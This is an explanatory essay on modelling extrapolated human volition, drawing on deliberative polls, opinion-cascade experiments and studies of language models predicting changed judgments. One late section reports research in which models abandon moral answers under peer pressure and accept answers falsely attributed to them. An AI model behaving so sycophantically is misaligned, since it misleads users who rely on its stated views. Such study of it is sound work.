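The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose Fred rates mercy at 5 and knows that in ten years he will rate it at either 3 or 7, with equal probability. His best guess should be 5, which predicts no change even though he is certain to change by two points. A gap between predicted and actual change therefore need not be an illusion. But Quoidbach and colleagues also asked some people directly how much they had changed or expected to change as a person, and found the same gap, so uncertainty about direction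 probably doesn't explain all of it. A modeller should still ask Fred for a range of possible future ratings, because a single guess leaves out the spread.

### Becoming the person you want to be

"More the people we wished we were" assumes that people would move towards their second-order wishes if they could. Psychologists have tested a modest version of this with personality traits. In 2015, Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed students for sixteen weeks in two studies and found that those who wanted to change a trait, such as becoming more extraverted or more emotionally stable, tended to change slightly in that direction. But in research published in 2020, Erica Baranski and colleagues followed people for longer and found little sign that wanting to change a trait predicted changing it.

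Acting on a wish to change seems to matter. In a 2019 study, Hudson and colleagues offered students weekly challenges, such as starting a conversation with a stranger. Students who completed more of them changed more in the way they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them didn't help, and students who did this sometimes changed in the opposite direction.

The largest test used a smartphone app that coached people for three months. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues reported in 2021 that, among about 1,500 participants, those who got the coaching said they had changed more than those on a waiting list. The changes were still there three months later. People who sign up for coaching may want to believe it worked, so the researchers also asked their friends and relatives, who noticed a difference in people who wanted to increase a trait but not in people who wanted to reduce one.

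Fred wants to hate less. A cautious forecast from these studies is that wishing alone will do little, and that after three months of practice he might say he hates Steve less, but his aunt might not notice a change. However, none of the studies measured hatred or gave participants the self-control that the idealising conditions would give Fred.

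## Discussion, social influence and divergent outcomes

Continued conversations with his aunt might help Fred more than three months of practice. The forecast should include them because Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate a Fred who decides everything "alone in a padded cell".

Evidence from *deliberative polls* suggests that a modeller couldn't avoid simulating conversations by giving Fred a written copy of everything his aunt would have told him. In these polls, researchers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, have them discuss it, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when researchers separated the information from the discussion in earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

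### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had time, good information and a varied group of people to talk to. It therefore recreates several of Yudkowsky's conditions at once, on a small scale. In September 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. The research organisation NORC recruited them from its nationally representative panel. It also recruited a control group of 844 people, who answered essentially the same questions without the briefing or discussions.

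The briefing gave arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A nonpartisan committee and experts with opposing views had checked it for balance. The organisers randomly divided the participants into groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Each group discussed the proposals with a moderator and agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. Participants rated every proposal from 0 to 10 before they came and again just before they left.

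Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, because many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the changes on these were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees settle in the United States | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
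| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Participants also came to like the other party more. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

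The researchers chose these 26 proposals because the parties were far apart on them, so random variation in people's answers could have narrowed the gaps a little. But this would also have happened in the control group, and on 20 proposals the change was significant even compared with that group. A more serious worry is that people willing to give up a weekend for politics may be unusually open to persuasion, although the participants and the control group began with very similar opinions of people who disagreed with them.

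Discussion brought the parties significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend brought them closer on the polarised ones because many people had formed their views without seriously considering the other side's arguments. If so, a model should predict large changes where people have heard only one side and smaller ones where they already know both, rather than assume that discussion always produces agreement.

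### Ten months later

The participants and the control group answered the policy questions again in July 2020 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). The researchers combined answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score running from liberal to conservative. The participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change seemed to disappear in comparison with the control group.

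Their voting intentions still differed. Shortly before the presidential election that November, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among the participants and by 4 in the control group. The researchers think the gap arose because the weekend had made participants more politically engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. That explanation is less certain than the gap, because it assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both engagement and votes.

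A modeller has to decide whether people's answers on the last day in Dallas are better evidence of what they would want than their answers in July. For consulting the public, Fishkin and colleagues prefer the Dallas answers, given while the arguments were fresh. They expect memories to fade as people go back to their usual friends and news.

Which answers better reflect a person's extrapolated volition depends on why people changed back. If they forgot the arguments, an idealised person with a better memory would have kept the new view. But if the new view depended on the company of twelve friendly strangers, the July answers may be closer to what the person thinks. Researchers could test this by mailing the briefing to half of the participants ten months later, without bringing them back together. If those people returned to their Dallas views, forgetting would be the likelier explanation.

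### When the group already agrees

Suppose Fred discusses Steve only with his cousins, who all favour revenge. Drawing on research with small groups, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a "law of group polarization", under which people who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after talking to each other. Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes of this shift that Sunstein and his collaborators identified.

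One way discussion can make people more extreme is through an imbalance in the arguments they hear. If each of five cousins knows two arguments for revenge that none of the others has thought of, and all five know the same argument for mercy, each begins with two arguments for revenge and one for mercy. After they share their arguments, each has ten for revenge and still one for mercy. They may all become more extreme even if they weigh the arguments fairly.

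The other cause is social comparison. If Fred sees that his cousins admire whoever sounds angriest, he may move towards the angriest position or keep his doubts to himself. His silence then makes the others think nobody has doubts.

The organisers in Dallas designed the weekend to weaken both causes. Mixed groups, balanced briefings and competing experts exposed everyone to arguments for both sides, and the moderators asked for any that people had missed. Participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, not by voting in front of the group. These features probably explain much of the difference from a conversation among cousins, but the organisers used them all at once, so the results don't show which mattered most. To find out, researchers could give like-minded groups the balanced briefing, give mixed groups no briefing, and ask for a show of hands in half the groups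 of each kind.

The condition "knew more" should remove the first cause, since a fully informed Fred would have heard the arguments for mercy that no cousin knew. It does not remove the second, because Fred could know every argument and still want his cousins' approval. The model therefore needs the test for endorsed change to decide whether that influence counts.

Deciding what counts as "balanced" also requires a judgment. The Dallas briefing presented a case for and against every proposal. If there are nine good arguments for sparing Steve and one for killing him, equal time would make the case for killing him look stronger than it is.

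### The same questions in parallel worlds

The weekend in Dallas and the rise in American support for same-sex marriage each happened only once, so neither shows whether the same people could have reached different views. To learn that, researchers need to start several similar groups with the same question and let each group's views develop separately.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans recruited online to ten separate groups, or "worlds". Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, they could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far in their own world. In the other two, they did not see this information.

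In the two worlds without influence, the parties didn't differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight they often did, but the direction varied between worlds. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others the parties took the opposite sides. For 13 of the 20 issues, the more supportive party was the Democrats in some worlds and the Republicans in others. For two of the eight worlds picked at random, there was a 49 per cent chance that the parties had swapped places on a given issue, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

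The first few people to answer had much influence on the outcome. The gap between the parties among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the outcome less well (the paper gives this correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another). Someone who saw only one of the worlds might attribute its divisions to the parties' deepest values, even though a different first ten people could have reversed those divisions.

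Macy and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,310 people, who had to explain and predict each party's position before giving their own opinion. This seems to have drawn their attention to the content of the statements. Divisions still reversed between worlds, but the first ten people mattered less than in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.42), and the result without influence mattered more (0.69). How much the outcome depends on the first people to answer therefore varies with how closely people consider the question itself.

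These worlds are the closest researchers have come to observing alternative moral histories. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, so the differences between their final views show how much could depend on chance. But the histories were very short, participants never argued with each other, and the question reminded them of their party each time. The researchers had also chosen issues on which people had few settled opinions, and they don't claim that views on something like abortion could be reversed so easily. How Fred's village divides over a new question about machines or genetics might depend on who speaks first, but his family's views on revenge are probably much harder to change.

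### When an early lead lasts

In other experiments, groups have corrected a bad start. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition that distinguishes these cases from those in which the bad start lasts. It applies when people choose one after another between two options, one of which has more appeal when both are equally popular. Let *d* be the difference between the options' chances of being chosen when they are tied, and *M* the jump in an option's chances when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If *M* is larger than *d*, the less appealing option can stay ahead permanently.

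Suppose the people of Fred's village vote in turn on whether to hang Steve, and each sees only which side is ahead. When the votes are tied, 45 per cent would vote to hang him and 55 per cent to spare him, so *d* is 0.10. A voter is 10 percentage points more likely to choose a side when it is ahead than when the votes are tied, and 10 points less likely when it is behind, so *M* is 0.20. While hanging is ahead, each voter has a 55 per cent chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to grow. In a very large village, hanging would take a permanent lead about 24 per cent of the time, even though most people would spare Steve when the votes are tied.

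If being ahead added only 3 points, a voter would choose hanging 48 per cent of the time even when it led. The lead would eventually disappear, and every large village would spare Steve.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with parallel groups, including the one by Macy and colleagues. They found that less appealing options could lock in when *M* was larger than *d*, and that groups generally corrected themselves otherwise. A modeller could therefore learn a lot about whether a question has one likely outcome or two by measuring how people respond to very small majorities.

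### Simulating many histories

A model can simulate the village, even though it can't run the real one again. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* describes an approach a modeller could borrow. The researchers ran experiments to measure how individuals responded to another person's opinion, turned the results into a simple update rule, and used it to simulate a large group. Participants usually kept their own opinion and rarely adopted the other person's. Even when they compromised, they gave more weight to their own.

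The choice of update rule can determine the result. Suppose Fred rates mercy at 2 out of 10 and his aunt rates it at 8. After one conversation, Fred is at 3.5 and she is at 6.5. This fits a rule in which each of them moves a quarter of the way towards the other every time they talk. Under that rule, they both end up at 5. It also fits a rule in which each of them always gives three quarters of the weight to their original view and one quarter to the other's current view. Under that rule, they settle at 3.2 and 6.8 and never agree, however many times they talk. An experiment with a single conversation can't distinguish these rules.

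*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* explains that models in which people always move closer to those they talk to lead to complete consensus unless some people are cut off from the rest. Real groups and societies keep disagreeing. If a modeller used such a rule, every simulated history would end in perfect agreement, but only because of the rule. Simple averaging also doesn't fit one result from Dallas, where both parties became more favourable to the trade agreement. If each party had only moved towards the other, the Democrats would have become less favourable.

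With a better rule, the modeller can run the village many times. Each run draws the villagers' uncertain starting states, who meets whom, and in what order. The test for endorsed change then rejects histories that depend on illegitimate influence. For each remaining history *h*, the modeller records the share of people, *p*ₕ, who end up supporting a proposal. If *p̄* is the average of these shares, the total variation in people's answers splits into two parts:

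*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) + average of (*p*ₕ − *p̄*)².

The first part measures disagreement within histories, and the second measures variation between them. Here are three sets of ten histories, all with average support of 50 per cent:

| What happens in the ten histories | Disagreement within histories | Variation between histories |
|---|---|---|
| Every group splits evenly | 0.25 | 0 |
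| Five groups all agree to the proposal and five all refuse | 0 | 0.25 |
| Support is 70% in five groups and 30% in the other five | 0.21 | 0.04 |

A report that gave only the average would make these three villages look the same.

Some variation between histories can arise just because the groups are small. If ten villagers each toss a coin, the number of heads will vary between runs even though no one influences anyone else. The modeller should therefore also simulate villages without social influence, much as Macy and colleagues did with two of their worlds.

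Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If five out of ten groups agree to the proposal, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 per cent. With 500 out of 1,000, the range is about 47 to 53 per cent. But extra runs don't correct a mistaken update rule, so the modeller should repeat the runs with every rule that fits the data and report how much the answers differ.

### When to leave a question open

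The village that always ends up evenly split calls for a different response from the one that always ends up unanimous but could go either way. Suppose the proposal is to abolish blood feuds. If every history ends in an even split, the model can confidently predict that people will still disagree after long reflection. There is little point in waiting for them to agree, and they have no common wish for an AI to carry out. If half of the histories end with everyone in favour and half with everyone against, people would agree, but nobody can yet say on which answer. Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave options open in such cases and wait for humanity to decide. An AI that acted immediately would make that decision for people.

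The village's totals don't show how each person's view varies across histories. In the evenly split village, Fred's aunt might support abolition in all ten histories while his uncle opposes it in all ten. Their volitions would then be clear and opposed. Or each might support it in five histories and oppose it in the other five, with changes in other villagers' views keeping the total at 50 per cent in every history. Neither would then have a predictable volition on the question. The model therefore has to track each person across histories as well as the total in each one.

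Counting the people on each side also misses how strong and clear their preferences are. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, and said that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. So an even split could still justify some action if one half cared a great deal and the other hardly at all.

The extra weight he gave to warnings also matters when simulated outcomes diverge. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this probably justified stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but probably not filling people's lives with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, if half of the simulated villages want to hang Steve and half want him to live, the system should keep him alive, because the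 village can still change its mind later. But the decision can't be postponed if Steve is dying and the village might or might not want to treat him, because doing nothing would let him die.

Yudkowsky said that if the spread is too large, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, but he gave no figure for how large that is.

Waiting for humanity to decide is less appealing if the first ten people to speak will determine the answer. Yudkowsky allowed the extrapolation to leave out social processes that people would not think worth including, and copying an early majority might be one of them. A modeller could simulate the villages again with everyone giving a private opinion before hearing anyone else's. If the villages then stopped diverging, copying caused most of the original variation. The villagers might accept copying when choosing which side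 of the road to drive on but object to it when deciding whether to execute someone.

Longer reflection might also make people's wishes diverge further. The forum post *CEV* points out that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike day to day, but would design very different universes if they had complete power. It suggests first finding what people's present wishes have in common, and only then extrapolating. In the comments, one reader replied that people might converge by compromising over their disagreements, and another that living together makes people's behaviour converge much faster than their values. Fred's village might agree in every history to put Steve on trial, though Fred's aunt wanted mercy and his cousins expected a hanging. A simulation that recorded only each person's deepest values would miss that agreement.

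## Language models as predictors of changed judgments

To simulate the village, a modeller has to predict what Fred will think after his aunt speaks, whatever words she uses. With the formal models of reasoning, somebody first has to translate her words into a list of statements or a set of weights. A *large language model*, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to compute which words are likely to come next, can work from her words directly. The modeller can give it a description of Fred, a quotation from his aunt and a question about what he thinks now, and it can continue the text from there.

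### Three kinds of prediction

A language model might reproduce the answers people give today, predict how far a speech will shift the average answer, or predict which people will change their minds. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers favour hanging Steve. Fred's aunt speaks to all of them, and then 15 of the 60 switch to mercy and 5 of the other 40 switch to hanging, leaving 50 in favour. One predictor repeats everybody's current answer. Another uses the correct net drop of 10 and predicts that 10 randomly chosen supporters of hanging will switch.

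| | Repeats current answers | Knows the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Current answers it gets right | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted change in support for hanging (really −10) | 0 | −10 |
| Changes of mind it gets right, out of 20 | 0 | 2.5 on average |
| Final answers it gets right | 80 | 75 on average |

The first predictor gets 80 per cent of the final answers right, although it contains no information about how people change. The second is exactly right about the village but does worse than the first on individuals. To extrapolate Fred's volition, a model has to do well on the third row, and a high score on any other row doesn't show that it can.

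### Current answers and average effects

The best-known results from 2024 are for the first two tasks. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer surveys as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, the models matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. So if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models got 68 per cent right. This is encouraging for describing Fred's starting state. But the two-week gap was meant to measure noise, and nobody tried to change the participants' minds during it.

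In the same year, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and did at least as well on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. A modeller could reasonably use it to guess which of two speeches would move the village more. But the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. The effects were also averages over many people.

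Results for individuals are much weaker. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to long earlier surveys. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they modeled at only about 0.2 on average. Noise in the human answers can't fully explain the low correlation, because if those answers had a reliability of 0.7, a perfect predictor of people's stable views would still reach about 0.84.

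In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They described it as able to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. It predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. Many of the experiments were gambling and learning games, in which people adjust their choices as they go, but learning which slot machine pays best is very different from reconsidering a moral judgment about revenge.

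### Quick and slow judgments in 2018

In an older project, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict the results of thinking for longer. Their paper, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), is about forecasting *slow judgments*, which people reach by reasoning step by step, looking things up or talking to others. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers hoped to predict them from a few slow judgments and many quick ones. Evans's slides for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, list Christiano's work on reflection as related. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with him, connects the project to a plan for training fast AI systems to predict the judgments that people reach with more and more help.

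Volunteers gave probabilities for two kinds of claim. For estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For statements by American politicians and journalists, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, then tested how well various methods predicted slow judgments they had held back. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

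| Method | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Predict that everyone gives the right answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict the typical answer to a true claim or a false one | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |

The method in the second row had the correct answers, but it did much worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent because people are often unsure or wrong. The correct answers helped only when combined with information about how people usually respond to true and false claims. The regression predicted the estimates best, though it used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person answering.

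Quick judgments carried some information. When Evans and colleagues hid about 97 per cent of the slow judgments during training, the regression's error on the estimates rose only to 0.114. But they concluded that their data had serious flaws. People's slow answers differed less from their quick ones than they had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made real differences between people hard to tell from noise. And with fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms could learn little from the questions' wording.

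Today's language models solve much of the last problem, since their training data already includes a great deal about whales and politicians. The other two are problems with the human data, and a better model won't fix them. The questions were also factual. The team had begun asking researchers how useful they found particular papers, which is closer to a value judgment, but too few volunteers took part.

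### Predicting whether a reply changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and mark any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models, including GPT-5.5, were given a post and one of the replies, and told to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed their view.

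Half of the replies had succeeded, so a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.18, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

Models with similar total error made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 16 per cent of the successful replies but predicted success for 75 per cent of the failures. GLM-4.7 missed 62 per cent of the successes and predicted success for 27 per cent of the failures. The instructions affected the mistakes just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked for an outside observer's prediction instead, all eight models predicted fewer changes of mind. Gemini wrongly predicted success much less often but missed many more successes, so its total error hardly changed. A modeller could therefore make Fred seem more or less open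 to persuasion by rewriting a line of the prompt.

Averaging several models probably wouldn't help much, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. Posters were also more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that were not in their post, while the models favoured replies that shared words with it. If this holds for Fred, a model would underestimate his aunt's influence on him whenever she brings up something he hasn't thought about.

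The test was hard in ways that a forecast about Fred might not be. The models had no information about each poster beyond a single post. Some replies counted as failures may have changed the poster's mind later in the exchange. The study also compares the models only with the posters themselves. Other people guessing the posters' reactions might have done little better than the models.

Extrapolation needs probabilities, so a yes or no answer is also a poor output. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a better format, in which a model rates, from 1 to 10, the chance that a poster will change their opinion. The researchers convert the rating to a probability and compare its error with that of always predicting the base rate. If 20 per cent of posters change their minds, a constant forecast of 20 per cent has a mean squared error of 0.16. A model that gives only probabilities of 0 or 1 and is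 right 80 per cent of the time has an error of 0.20. It does worse than the constant forecast, which uses no information about individual posters.

Having the language model react to the argument at all may also be a mistake. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), language models only rate features of a text, such as how interesting it is, and a separate statistical model trained on the forum's arguments makes the predictions. The statistical model can learn from people how much each feature matters.

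Group discussion also makes changes in judgment harder to predict. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of just shifting together, so a forecast of the average would miss much of what happened. The support that people voiced in the discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when it came with well-justified arguments. Nobody has that information before a discussion starts, so to use it for Fred's village, a model would first have to predict what the villagers will say.

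### Following a conversation turn by turn

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's views changed during a conversation. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial leaning, and the person rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 after every message. Among the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, about half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually went part of the way back. Surveying people only before and after the conversation would not have recorded this partial reversal.

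The researchers then built simulated listeners. One was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person. Another stored its beliefs separately in a *Bayesian network*, which links a few related beliefs by probabilities. For the claim "social media are making people stupid", a related belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A language model splits each message into separate claims, fixed equations update the network, and the language model puts the result into words. The network and equations are a small version of the starting state and update rule that a model of Fred needs, although the researchers chose how strongly each listener responds to logic, emotion and authority instead of estimating it from people.

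One test used a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The ordinary language model changed its rating more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation, its rating moved by 89 points after the repetition and by less than one point after the arguments. Giving the language model a description of the belief network didn't fix this. The listener that used equations to update its belief network changed its rating less after the repetition than after the arguments, as we would hope.

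The three listeners performed almost equally well when compared with real people. For a single claim, Moore and colleagues simulated conversations from the starting beliefs of real participants and compared the results with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the listener with the network, 0.145 for each of the other two, and 0.151 when people were compared with each other. They treat this as a pilot result because the gaps are small and they had few people to compare. It also may not mean much that the listeners had lower errors than people did, since a forecast near the middle of a group is usually closer to any one member than a randomly chosen member is.

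So a listener that is swayed by repetition alone can score almost as well as one that isn't, if the test conversations contain real arguments. But the two would give very different forecasts if Fred's cousins only kept repeating that Steve must die.

### When a few letters change the meaning

A model that agrees closely with people's current moral judgments can also stop agreeing when the question changes slightly. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios with small edits. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original scenarios or the edited ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

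| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

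The ratings of all four models tested correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the edited ones. The edits shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

The evidence is less clear for Centaur and Llama 3.1, whose ratings moved by 1.25 and 1.18 points. The correlation between a scenario's original and edited ratings was 0.54 for people, 0.83 for Centaur and 0.80 for Llama, but neither model's correlation differed significantly from people's after correction for multiple comparisons. A separate test, however, found that the edits affected people's ratings differently from each model's. Centaur performed much like Llama, the model it started from, so its training on millions of human responses seems to have made almost no difference here.

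Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar strings of words rather than to similar meanings. That would be a serious problem for a model of Fred, who would react very differently to hearing that Steve had killed his brother than to hearing that Steve had kissed his brother. But they tested only four older models, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. Some of the edited scenarios, such as one that involves removing a pepperoni pizza from a dead body, are also odd enough that people may have disagreed about what was happening.

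Two 2026 studies tested the wording of moral questions on other models, but neither repeated this experiment. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), an independent researcher's study of five more recent models, included ten pairs of scenarios with the same meaning but different wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. This is reassuring about paraphrases, but a model that ignored small edits altogether could pass the test and still treat "shaming" and "shaving" as the same.

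van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found the opposite problem, with models changing their verdicts when they had little reason to. They used 2,939 disputes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits flipped 7.5 per cent of the verdicts of four models, which is about as often as the models' verdicts varied anyway. Retelling the same dispute from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. It remains open whether the newest models would pass Schröder and colleagues' test, and somebody could find out cheaply, since the scenarios and the human ratings already exist.

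### A model's own reflection

Language models can now produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a modeller describes Fred's situation to such a model, its conclusion may differ from what Fred would think after reflection. In the 2018 results, the method that gave the right answer was a poor predictor of what people concluded. A model could likewise be right that Steve deserves mercy but wrong that Fred would come to agree.

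Madur compared the same five models with and without extra reasoning on 100 moral scenarios. The reasoning changed between 1 and 9 per cent of a model's verdicts, and more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis, in 9 to 19 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, perhaps two dozen words, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Neither amount corresponds to any known length of human thought, so "thinking mode" can't substitute for Fred's extra week.

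Reasoning also left some models sensitive to things that should not matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 cases to four reasoning models and varied the format of the request, for example by asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Changing the format flipped 19.4 per cent of the verdicts. When the models' written reasoning included rechecking in every format, their verdicts agreed across formats 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when it included none. Ambiguous cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

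Social pressure changes models' answers in ways that look more human. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it arguments from three other copies of itself, and recorded its new answer. When all three copies disagreed with the first answer, the five more capable models abandoned it in 41.5 per cent of trials and the two weaker ones in 91.5 per cent. Most of the more capable models kept their first answer if even one copy agreed with it, much as people in classic conformity experiments resist a majority more easily when they have an ally.

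To predict people from this kind of resemblance, a modeller also needs the right rates. Forecasting what happens when Fred's three cousins all disagree with him requires the rate at which people like Fred give in, and here the rate more than doubled between one group of models and the other. Wang and Koch also found that responses to pressure vary between generations of models. They told models that an answer they had not preferred was their own previous answer, a method similar to Hall and colleagues' trick with the glued slip. GPT-4o favoured the planted answer in about 90 per cent of trials, while the five newer models did so in 12 to 42 per cent.

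Hall and colleagues' participants failed to correct about half of their reversed answers. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a model can become harder to fool without becoming more like a person. Developers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't defend opinions it never gave, but a modeller predicting what Fred would do needs to include his chance of being fooled, even if the test for endorsed change later excludes that outcome.

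## Predictions that change the reflection they predict

A model could correctly predict how everyone in a village would reflect, but become wrong once the villagers hear its forecast. Suppose a system announces that most villagers would give up blood feuds after long reflection. Some may give them up because they expect their neighbours to, while others may cling to them because they resent the forecast. A prediction that changes what it predicts in this way is called a *reflexive prediction*.

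In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Herbert Simon answered him in a 1954 paper on election forecasts, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in a paper on prices the same year, *The Predictability of Social Events*. The latter two distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

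Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces p, with both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. When the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, and when it is 1, the outcome can't be higher. If R is continuous, the two must therefore be equal for some p, so at least one public forecast would come true however strongly people react.

That doesn't mean anybody can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

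Yudkowsky's proposal runs into the same difficulty. His system would predict whether anything we do now threatens what people will later value. But its own output would be one of the main influences on that future. To predict what people will value, it has to predict its own output, which depends on what they will value. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid infinite recursion. The 1954 papers suggest that the recursion could be stopped by looking for an output that stays correct after people have responded to it.

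### A correct forecast that differs from the baseline

Suppose that 45 per cent of the villagers would come to reject blood feuds if they reflected without hearing any forecast. This is the unassisted baseline. If the system announces a forecast p, the share becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. Of every 100 villagers, 30 would reject feuds whatever they heard and 20 would never reject them. The other 50 reject feuds in proportion to the forecast, so if it is 60 per cent, 30 of them do.

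The system starts by announcing the baseline, then corrects its forecast to match what happened:

| Forecast | Share who then reject feuds |
|---|---|
| 45% | 52.5% |
| 52.5% | 56.25% |
| 56.25% | 58.1% |
| 60% (after many corrections) | 60% |

Each correction halves the forecast's remaining distance from 60 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is exactly right, but it is 15 points higher than the share who would have rejected feuds without a forecast. Only a forecast of 30 per cent leaves the share at 45 per cent, and that forecast is false.

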